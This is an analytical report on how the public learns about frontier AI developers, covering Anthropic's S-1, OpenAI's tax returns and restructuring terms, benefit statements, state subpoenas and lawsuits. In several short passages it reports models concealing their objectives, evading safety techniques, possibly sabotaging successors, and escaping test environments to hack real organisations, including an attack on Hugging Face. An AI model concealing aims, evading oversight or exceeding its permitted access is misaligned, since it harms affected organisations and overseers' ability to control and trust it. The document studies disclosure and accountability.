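Anthropic's first regular report will be its 10-K for 2026. It is due by the end of March 2027, because companies new to reporting get the longest deadline regardless of size. Until then, Anthropic must report only the events that trigger an 8-K.

### Disputes and accidents

Anthropic also had to tell investors about its conflict with the Pentagon. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to allow the military every lawful use of its models, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan (2026),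 in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing.

The dispute and the June directive that took two of the company's models off the market had been public for months. The S-1 listed the consequences in one place, including the chance that customers would delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

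Some of the warnings describe past events. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic conceded people had got around its safeguards and might do so again. The company disclosed that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline". It also warned that misbehaving models could undermine its research or plant weaknesses in their successors.

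The public first learned of the most serious accidents from Anthropic's website. By early August the company had posted an investigation of three incidents in which its models got into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. No SEC form required Anthropic to publish the investigation, and the company was not yet subject to regular reporting.

### What was new

The table sorts Anthropic's disclosures by the seven questions an outsider would ask of an AGI holder.

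| Question | What Anthropic told investors | New or already public |
|---|---|---|
| What can the strongest unreleased system do? | Its most capable models could meaningfully help people who want to make chemical or biological weapons | Mostly public; the August risk report had described a stronger unreleased model |
| What is it used for? | Models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research | The coding was public; the research threshold was new |
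| Who can command it? | SEC forms do not ask | Nothing new |
| What has gone wrong? | Failed safeguards, models that conceal their aims, an acceleration noticed late | The hacking incidents were public; the late discovery was new |
| What money and computing power does it consume? | Full accounts and $895.4 billion in commitments | Almost all new |
| What agreements bind it? | Large cloud contracts, the Pentagon dispute | Several deals and the dispute were public; the total was new |
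| Who decides on release? | The founders' votes and the trust's choice of directors | The trust was public; the founders' 50.1% was new |

On the first two questions, Anthropic's voluntary publications were often more specific. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report covered a model that the company was using internally and did not plan to release. In it, Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company's research institute had reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software.

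Voting power is only indirect evidence of who would decide to release or withhold a model. But Mowshowitz did find a clear signal in the filing that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company but will not slow its development of stronger models unless the rest of the industry does too. He thinks the business plan depends on AI that improves AI, because Anthropic told investors that rivals would beat it if it didn't achieve this.

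### What other companies' filings reveal

The first securities filing to reveal much about Anthropic was the registration statement of a competitor, SpaceX, which owns the AI lab formerly called xAI. SpaceX published it while Anthropic was still private. *Anthropic's S-1*, the investment platform Augment's attempt to reconstruct Anthropic's then-unpublished filing, notes that SpaceX's statement disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract. Under the contract, SpaceX supplied Anthropic with computing power, and PitchBook reports that either side could end it with 90 days' notice. Although Anthropic's draft was confidential, the company could not stop a supplier from filing a contract that mattered to the supplier's shareholders. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's S-1 also lists SpaceX as one of a few customers on whom Anthropic relies for much of its revenue.

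Microsoft's filings have also provided evidence of OpenAI's losses. In October 2025, when OpenAI had published no accounts, Microsoft reported that its share of OpenAI's losses had cut its own quarterly profit by $3.1 billion, which implied that OpenAI had lost more than $11 billion in three months.

The technology groups disclose far less about their own laboratories. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 included the cost of developing general AI models in "Alphabet-level activities", which also include shared corporate costs. The report gave a $10.5 billion loss for this category but no separate figure for Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory. Microsoft reports results for three lines of business, none of which is AI research. Meta reported a $17.7 billion loss for its virtual-reality division in 2024, but it counted most of its AI spending in the same segment as Facebook and Instagram.

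Companies in general now write more about AI in their annual reports, but not much more specifically. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 43% of companies mentioned AI risks in their reports for 2024, most often legal and competitive risks. A company counts towards the 43% even if it writes only that AI regulation may raise its costs, without disclosing anything about what it has built.

OpenAI has not published a registration statement. It plans to list in 2027, so the public version of its June draft may not appear for months. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named Cooley and Wachtell as the law firms working on the draft. Until OpenAI publishes it, outsiders cannot compare the two leading specialist developers' accounts, commitments or risks on the same terms.

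### Danger as a cost to the company

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic's prospectus presents harms only as risks to Anthropic. With the charity Oxfam, he keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the damage. Comparing the prospectus with this register, he finds that it mentions people's over-reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of their skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm the company's products could do to everyone else.

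Some of his examples, such as Dutch residents whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, did not involve Anthropic, so it is hard to blame the company for omitting them. His broader criticism is sound, because the materiality test leaves out harms to other people that will never cost the company money. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a separate duty to report on its effects on others, but experts told the Associated Press that it has wide freedom in how it measures them (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)).

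Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic played down the danger itself. He writes that extinction gets only brief mentions in the passive voice, and that the company treats controlling its models mostly as an ordinary business difficulty. The wording supports him. Anthropic told investors that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In September Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making models behave as intended, had written much more bluntly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

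The case for trusting the filing anyway is that Anthropic can be sued over it, as State of AI argued before the S-1 came out. It said that for five years, warnings about extinction had done Anthropic little harm and had even helped it stand out from competitors, whereas risk factors are statements "made under liability" to people deciding whether to buy shares. It also predicted that the company would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputational damage and lawsuits, and the S-1 largely did.

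Liability works best on statements that someone can later prove false. It gives readers good reason to believe the revenue figures and spending commitments, and it probably forced the correction about the research threshold. It does much less to make opinions about remote dangers reliable. Lawyers will add any risk whose disclosure might protect the company in court, but will avoid wording that sounds like a confession. Anthropic lists its own candour as a risk because its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". Hubinger's post is therefore probably a better guide than the filing to what Anthropic's safety researchers believe, even though nobody could sue him for being wrong.

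## Reports by nonprofits, charities and public benefit corporations

A developer's legal form can oblige it to account to people other than investors. Tax-exempt organisations must make public an annual return, Form 990. State attorneys general supervise charities and can demand their records. A public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit, has to tell its shareholders how well it has pursued that benefit. All these duties apply to OpenAI, because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC that builds its models. Anthropic is a PBC with no charity above it. Google DeepMind has none of these duties, since its parent is an ordinary for-profit corporation, as Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*

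### OpenAI's tax returns

Form 990 shows a nonprofit's income, spending and assets, and what it pays its directors, officers and best-paid staff. The nonprofit must also describe its mission and main programmes. Separate schedules cover its grants, its related organisations, and its loans to insiders and business deals with them. Anyone can ask to see the last three returns, though most charities are allowed to withhold their donors' names.

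The information is old by the time it is published. A return for a calendar year is due the following May, and an automatic extension moves that to November. OpenAI's return for 2024 appeared in November 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so a payment made in January 2024 could have gone undisclosed for 22 months.

OpenAI's early tax returns were revealing because the nonprofit itself ran the laboratory. The return for 2016 showed that it had paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, more than $1.9 million. The next year's return showed that it had spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its total spending. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company and moved most of its staff and research there. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* shows that for 2024 the nonprofit reported revenue of $691,000, expenses of $7.78 million and assets of $14.7 million. Lévesque cites PitchBook data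 that put the whole business's revenue that year at more than $3.7 billion, over 5,000 times the nonprofit's revenue.

These returns reveal little about the company because the form covers the nonprofit's own finances. A subsidiary with separate books appears mainly in the schedule on related organisations, where the nonprofit reports the subsidiary's name, what it does, and a few figures on ownership and payments between the two. The form does not require the nonprofit to report what the subsidiary has trained or how much computing power it used. The schedule on insider deals has a similar gap because it covers the nonprofit's own transactions. The *OpenAI Report Card*, compiled by critics, lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which three of OpenAI's leaders held shares. The critics learned of those shareholdings from the lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring.

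A series of returns is more useful for tracking how an organisation describes itself. When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the IRS that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organisations and no role in commercial products, according to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Fortune compared the mission statements in nine returns and counted six changes. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". For 2024, OpenAI wrote only that it would ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the wording has legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether a nonprofit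 deserves its exemption.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor, told Fortune that it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety without a mention of it. His concern is fair, but the form asks only for a brief description. The legal mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the 2025 restructuring did not change and which Delaware's attorney general interprets as including safe development. The shorter wording on the form is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted to emphasise than of any change in its duties.

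The nonprofit could lawfully file its 2025 return as late as mid-November 2026. The return should show how the nonprofit values its stake in the company, a stake that outside advocates put at close to $200 billion.

### The 2025 restructuring terms

Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose, so state attorneys general do it for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business in the state, and can order people to testify under oath and hand over records without first filing a lawsuit.

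In 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent more than a year reviewing it with outside lawyers and an investment bank, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's inquiry took a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI gave up on ending the nonprofit's control, and in October 2025 both offices agreed not to object to a revised plan.

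Under the terms, the nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Outsiders can therefore see unusually clearly, at least on paper, who decides on release.

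The table separates what the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes public from what it gives to the attorney general. Delaware's terms are very similar.

| Subject | For the public | For the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the mission | A "fully public" report at least once a year | Meetings with senior company staff every quarter and with nonprofit directors every six months |
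| Safety committee | Its general powers, as the memorandum describes them | The contract that lets it approve or block the company's actions, and advance notice of material changes to its authority |
| Control of the company | The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles | 21 days' notice, with all material facts, before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for itself |

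The attorney general can also hire experts to review those last transactions at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum does not require the office to keep information secret or to publish it, and California's public records law exempts the attorney general's investigation files from disclosure. The public therefore cannot obtain most of the information on which the two offices based their decision.

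### What the terms produced in 2026

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan (Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025)). In September 2026 the coalition checked whether OpenAI had kept each of the terms (Not For Private Gain, 2026). It often wrote "presumed compliant" because nothing was public about the meetings with the attorneys general or the safety committee's contract. It found no sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. The safety committee consists of part-time directors.

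The best evidence that the committee acts is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in the restructuring lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. The public still does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

Another term gave the nonprofit a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who does not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors serve on both boards.

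OpenAI had not published its first annual report by September, though the one-year mark was not until late October. No report is known to have followed. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain which decisions count as "safety and security" and when the committee learned of the incidents that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. It also asks whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a stock market listing. The memorandum requires none of this detail, only that the reports "demonstrate" progress towards the mission, a requirement poorly suited to getting bad news from a company.

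### Benefit statements at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Delaware requires every public benefit corporation to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, the facts on how the company did by those standards, and the board's assessment. The company does not have to file the statement with the state, publish it or have anyone check it, unless its charter or bylaws require it. Many other states require a yearly report to shareholders and the public, and an article in Claims Journal (2026) describes that rule rather than Delaware's.

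Only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance the interests they are required to balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Anthropic's listing in November therefore made a lawsuit much easier, since 2% of the company would have cost about $35 billion at the first day's valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion.

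The listing should also make Anthropic's benefit statements public. A statement to shareholders can stay private when a company has a few hundred investors bound by confidentiality agreements. Once anyone can buy a share, the statement will almost certainly leak if the company does not post it. People who bought shares in November 2026 should receive a statement by November 2028.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
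|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Delaware PBC since 2021 | Delaware PBC since October 2025 | Nevada benefit corporation from March 2023 to May 2024 |
| Stated benefit | Responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" | AGI that benefits all of humanity | A positive effect on society and the environment as a whole |
| Report it owes or owed | To shareholders, every two years | The same, plus a public report every year | A yearly report, also posted online |
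| Yardstick | Chosen by the board | Progress towards the mission, with no set measures | An independent body's standard |
| Published so far | No benefit statement known | None by September 2026 | None known |

None of the three companies is known to have published results under these duties, so nobody can compare their results yet. Anthropic's risk reports and system cards, which describe tests of its models, cover some of the same topics in far more detail than a benefit statement would need to. But Anthropic publishes them under its own policies and state AI law, and they cover the dangers of particular models rather than whether the company as a whole has served humanity.

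xAI had the strictest reporting duty on paper. Nevada requires benefit corporations to measure themselves against a standard written by an outside body. These standards mostly cover matters like employees, customers and the environment, so even a diligent report might have omitted dangerous capabilities. The duty was also easy to escape. Elon Musk's company gave up its benefit status in the same months that he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change was in Nevada's company records from May 2024 but did not become widely known until August 2025. xAI is now part of SpaceX and owes no benefit report.

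A Delaware PBC can drop its status too, if a majority of its shares are voted in favor. OpenAI would find this harder than most, because it needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated benefit, and the nonprofit must notify California's attorney general 21 days before approving a change.

### Effort and results

Critics of benefit reports say the reports describe how hard a company tried and leave out what it achieved. Delaware's requirement to report facts about success may not prevent this, because the board chooses the objectives. For example, if Anthropic's board chose supporting safety research as an objective, it could report the number of researchers the company employs. That figure would be factual and favourable, but it wouldn't help readers judge whether the company's models had become safer. Ebrahim makes a related objection in Claims Journal, that the board decides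 what to report about both benefits and harms.

Form 990 has the same weakness, because it asks a nonprofit to describe its accomplishments in its three largest programmes "as measured by expenses". The OpenAI Foundation said in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, and Not For Private Gain expects such giving to feature prominently in the company's first annual report. The amount given in grants does not show whether the company controls its models.

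Reporting effort rather than results has some merit, because no company can measure its long-term benefit to humanity after one year or count the catastrophes it prevented. Results can also mislead, because a developer that looks harder for misbehaviour will find more of it and may appear more dangerous than a careless rival. But a board could already report some results, such as how often its models escaped test environments, how many of those escapes its own staff caught, and how long that took. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A board seems unlikely to choose detection time as a measure voluntarily.

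### Can attorneys general fill the gap?

Weak public reports would matter less if attorneys general used their powers to get the rest, and several have demanded information from OpenAI. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed the company over possible harm to users, days after it filed its confidential draft for a listing (Condon (2026), *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). After the Hugging Face attack, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) demanded records from the OpenAI group, expressly including the Foundation. California then issued a subpoena (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). Delaware had also issued one by early November, a year after approving the restructuring (Baker (2026), *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

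California then sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. A benefit report can omit this kind of result, so the complaint supports the case for attorneys general in one respect. The number needs some caution, since it comes from one side of a lawsuit and could cover anything from a brief unauthorised connection to a break-in.

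In the same complaint, California alleges that OpenAI resisted its subpoena by answering with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, the regular meetings that the 2025 terms require had not fully informed the attorney general's office either. An attorney general can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and an office that does not know about an incident cannot easily tell that a company has left it out.

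California brought the case under its consumer protection and public nuisance laws, and Alabama's subpoena also rests on consumer law. Charity supervision gives an attorney general grounds to ask whether OpenAI is keeping to its mission. It also entitles the attorney general to advance notice, which no other developer's regulator gets. But the states have used more ordinary powers to investigate the most serious accident so far. Those powers apply whether or not a developer has a nonprofit, so they cover Anthropic and Google too. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14.

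The public learned of the 80 losses of control because California chose to sue and put the number in its complaint. Much more of what OpenAI gave the attorney general's office could become public if the case reaches trial, but most of it will probably stay in the office's files if the two sides settle early.

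## Evidence from lawsuits

Anyone who sues an AI developer may, like an attorney general, be able to force it to hand over documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel documents and testimony from the other. Discovery has probably made more of AI developers' internal emails and sworn testimony public than any other legal channel.

### How discovery works

A plaintiff needs a legal claim and, in federal court, an injury. Except in FOIA suits, which seek the records themselves, nobody can sue just to get information. The developer usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the case, and judges often delay most discovery until they rule on that request. In shareholder fraud suits, a 1995 law generally requires this delay.

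If the case goes forward, each side can demand documents, send written questions and take depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. Federal rules normally allow each side ten depositions of up to seven hours. A party has 30 days to answer a request for documents, though disputes over the answer can last months. Both sides can also subpoena outsiders, such as a developer's investors or cloud supplier. If a party destroys evidence or defies an order to produce it, the judge can impose fines or, in serious cases, tell the jury to assume that the missing evidence would have hurt that party's case.

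A party to a lawsuit can demand only material that is relevant to a claim or defence and worth the burden of producing it. The plaintiff's choice of claims therefore largely determines what the public learns. An author who sues over pirated books can get the developer's download records, but has no right to its tests of whether a model can design a pathogen. A secret AGI system that had injured nobody might never come up in a lawsuit.

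Most of what the parties exchange stays private. They usually agree on a court order, called a protective order, that keeps the material confidential and often lets only the lawyers and their experts see the most sensitive documents. In 2024 OpenAI let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its training data only on an offline computer in a secure room. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that such protective orders do not violate the right to free speech.

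A document normally becomes public when someone files it with the court or shows it to a jury. A party that wants to keep a filed document secret must ask the judge to seal it. Federal courts in California, where many of the AI cases are, require "compelling reasons" to seal evidence on the central issues, and they do not accept embarrassment as one.

A settlement usually ends disclosure, because the parties stop filing evidence and can keep their terms private. In one extreme case, Musk's company sued Apple and OpenAI together, then settled with Apple, and the judge refused to show the terms even to OpenAI (AppleInsider, *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI*, 2026).

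### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed its charitable mission. He wanted tens of billions of dollars, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring and the removal of both men, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

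The case depended on what the founders had promised one another, so the evidence was most detailed on who would control OpenAI and who would profit. In November 2024 Musk's lawyers filed a batch of early emails, including one from September 2017 in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, warned Musk that a proposed company structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Few public documents show as clearly that a developer's own leaders worried about one person gaining such power.

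Brockman's private notes from the same month were more embarrassing for OpenAI. He wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial. OpenAI said Musk's side had taken them out of context, and a diary entry is better evidence of what someone was thinking than of why he acted. In May Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). Without the trial, the public would probably not have learned the value of his stake until OpenAI filed a registration statement.

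Depositions revealed more about November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a few days and told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid". Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said in video testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth. She also said Musk had been "creating chaos" among the company's executives.

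The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Fortune). Their verdict was only advisory (DW), but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said on X that he would appeal (Miami Herald). If the judge had ruled on the deadline at the start, most of this evidence would have stayed private.

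OpenAI called the suit an attempt to weaken a competitor of Musk's own AI company. A competitor's lawyers pick the most damaging pages, so single quotations can mislead. Given the claims, those lawyers also had little reason to ask what OpenAI's strongest unreleased model could do. The trial produced the testimony about delays by the safety committee only because Musk was challenging the restructuring that set out the committee's powers.

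### The copyright cases

By 2023 leading developers had mostly stopped describing their training data. Copyright lawsuits by authors and publishers have since made some of the details public.

In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup stated in a June 2025 ruling that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, at least five million of them from the pirate site Library Genesis. He held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, which cancelled a trial planned for December. Even after the settlement, in January 2026, the court unsealed documents on "Project Panama", a 2024 plan to buy millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scan them. The company had written that it did not want the project known.

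Meta tried to black out internal messages about its own use of Library Genesis. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets. An engineer wrote in one message that downloading pirated files on a company laptop "doesn't feel right". A memo recorded that the AI team had received approval to use the site after "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Chhabria later ruled for Meta on whether training was fair use, so here too the plaintiffs lost their main argument, although their lawsuit had made internal information public.

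| Case | Fact revealed | Document | Event | Public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | Sutskever feared that Musk could gain sole control of AGI | Email filed with a complaint | Sept 2017 | Nov 2024 | 7 years |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Brockman wondered how to reach $1 billion | Private notes quoted in a court order | Sept 2017 | Jan 2026 | 8 years |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Sutskever had accused Altman of lying | Deposition | Late 2023 | Late 2025 | 2 years |
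| Authors v. Anthropic | Anthropic took five million books from Library Genesis | Court ruling | June 2021 | June 2025 | 4 years |
| Authors v. Meta | An engineer was uneasy about piracy | Internal message | April 2023 | Jan 2025 | 21 months |
| Authors v. OpenAI | OpenAI had deleted two sets of books used to train GPT-3 | Letter from its lawyers | Mid-2022 | May 2024 | 2 years |

Discovery can also expose people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and sought ChatGPT conversations to see how often the model reproduced its articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. That duty lasted until September. In November she ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI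 objected that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

The newspaper needed the ChatGPT logs because a sample that OpenAI picked itself would prove little. But people who had confided in ChatGPT had no say in whether their chats were shared, and removing names does not always hide who wrote something. The logs could also help show what people use AI for, but the protective order allows only the lawyers and their experts to study them.

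### Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon

A company can also use a lawsuit to learn what the government has done to it. When someone challenges an agency's decision, the agency must normally give the court the "administrative record", the documents it considered in making the decision. The agency compiles this record itself, and the challenger usually gets no discovery beyond it.

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Lawfare reported that both sides in the San Francisco case agreed that the judge could decide it on the written evidence. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail how the government made its decision.

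The entire rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating Anthropic's contract. He wrote it three days after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation on social media. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic saw these papers only after it sued. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed the company about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

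The evidence also showed how little the Pentagon had told Congress. The law required it to tell several committees which milder measures it had considered, but Hegseth sent them six identical letters that did not discuss any. An internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP" on the president's authority.

Some court papers concern who can command a government AI system and what agreements govern it. The terms for the Pentagon's version of Claude allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce the bans technically, because it could not read the military's prompts or shut the model down. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but he left that claim out of a second statement he submitted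 a week later.

Lin held the gaps in the file against the government. She found nothing in it to explain how Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and no sign that anyone had considered less severe measures. An agency can lose a lawsuit because it lacks records, whereas a FOIA requester who is told that an agency has none usually learns little more.

Michael's email was not in the administrative record. Lin admitted it because courts accept outside evidence when an agency seems to have acted in bad faith, and because constitutional claims are not limited to that record. Anthropic had the email because Michael had sent it to the company. Another plaintiff challenging the same decision might never have known it existed.

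The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation in September. According to its majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government users' tasks more than once, and a dispute had arisen over its use in an overseas military operation. Lin had given similar evidence less weight. By her account, the disease-control agency whose requests Claude refused had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation. Neither court named the operation, so the public learned that the military had used Claude in one but not what Claude did there.

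Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

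### State secrets and sovereign immunity

Suing over a classified AGI project would be much harder. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of a lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege.

The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in 1953, in a suit by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. The widows asked for the accident report, and the justices, who did not read it, let the air force withhold it. In 2000 the daughter of one victim obtained the declassified report, which described maintenance failures but no secret equipment. When the families went back to court, the judges accepted that the air force could honestly have thought parts of the report sensitive in the early Cold War.

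The state secrets privilege sometimes ends a whole case. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The CIA was not a defendant, but the government intervened to claim the privilege. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five. The majority accepted that much of the story was already public, but thought that any defence by Jeppesen would risk exposing secrets. Someone harmed by an AGI system that a contractor built for an intelligence agency could likewise lose before discovery begins.

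Sovereign immunity is a separate obstacle, because nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, which Congress has given only for certain kinds of claim. The Administrative Procedure Act lets plaintiffs such as Anthropic ask a court to stop or reverse unlawful official action, but not to award damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some suits for damages over officials' negligence, but not over combat or decisions that involve policy judgement. If a government model escaped a test and disabled a hospital's network, the hospital would have to show that the decision to run the test was careless and not a judgement about policy.

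Contractors can share some of this protection when they build equipment to the government's precise specifications. A developer that ran the same test for its own purposes would not have this defence, so a government takeover could remove one way for the public to find out what happened.

### Shareholders' right to inspect the books

Anyone who owns even one share in a Delaware company can inspect some internal documents without first suing over suspected wrongdoing. The shareholder needs a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement, and some credible evidence for the suspicion. If the company refuses, the shareholder can ask a Delaware judge to order the inspection.

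This right helped expose poor oversight at Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders obtained board papers and used them to argue that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. Their suit settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. An AI company's board minutes could likewise show whether its directors had heard about a loss of control or had ever asked about one.

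In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders can now generally inspect only listed types of formal document, including minutes of board and committee meetings, papers given to directors, and recent financial statements. They must describe precisely what they want and why. Before the change, judges sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails, as in a 2019 ruling against Palantir, a data-analysis company that had conducted important business informally. A judge can now go beyond the list only if the company lacks certain formal records, or if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that particular documents are essential.

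Companies had complained that inspection was becoming an expensive form of discovery before any lawsuit was filed. The new rules limit that expense, but they also make it easier for executives to keep a subject from shareholders by discussing it in messages instead of sending the board a paper.

Now that Anthropic is listed, anyone who buys a share has this right, however much voting power the founders hold. But the company can insist on confidentiality, so the public may see nothing unless the shareholder later sues and files the documents in court.

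### Discovery compared with FOIA

| | Discovery | FOIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Someone with a legal claim that survives early challenges | Anyone |
| Scope | Documents and testimony relevant to the case, from companies, officials and outsiders | Existing records of federal agencies, on any subject |
| Cost | Often millions of dollars | Often little, unless the requester sues |
| Speed | Usually a year or more | 20 working days in law, often months or years in practice |
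| Compulsion | Testimony under oath, with penalties for hiding evidence | A court can order the release of records that are not exempt |
| Who sees the result | The parties, then the public if someone files it unsealed | The requester, who can publish it |

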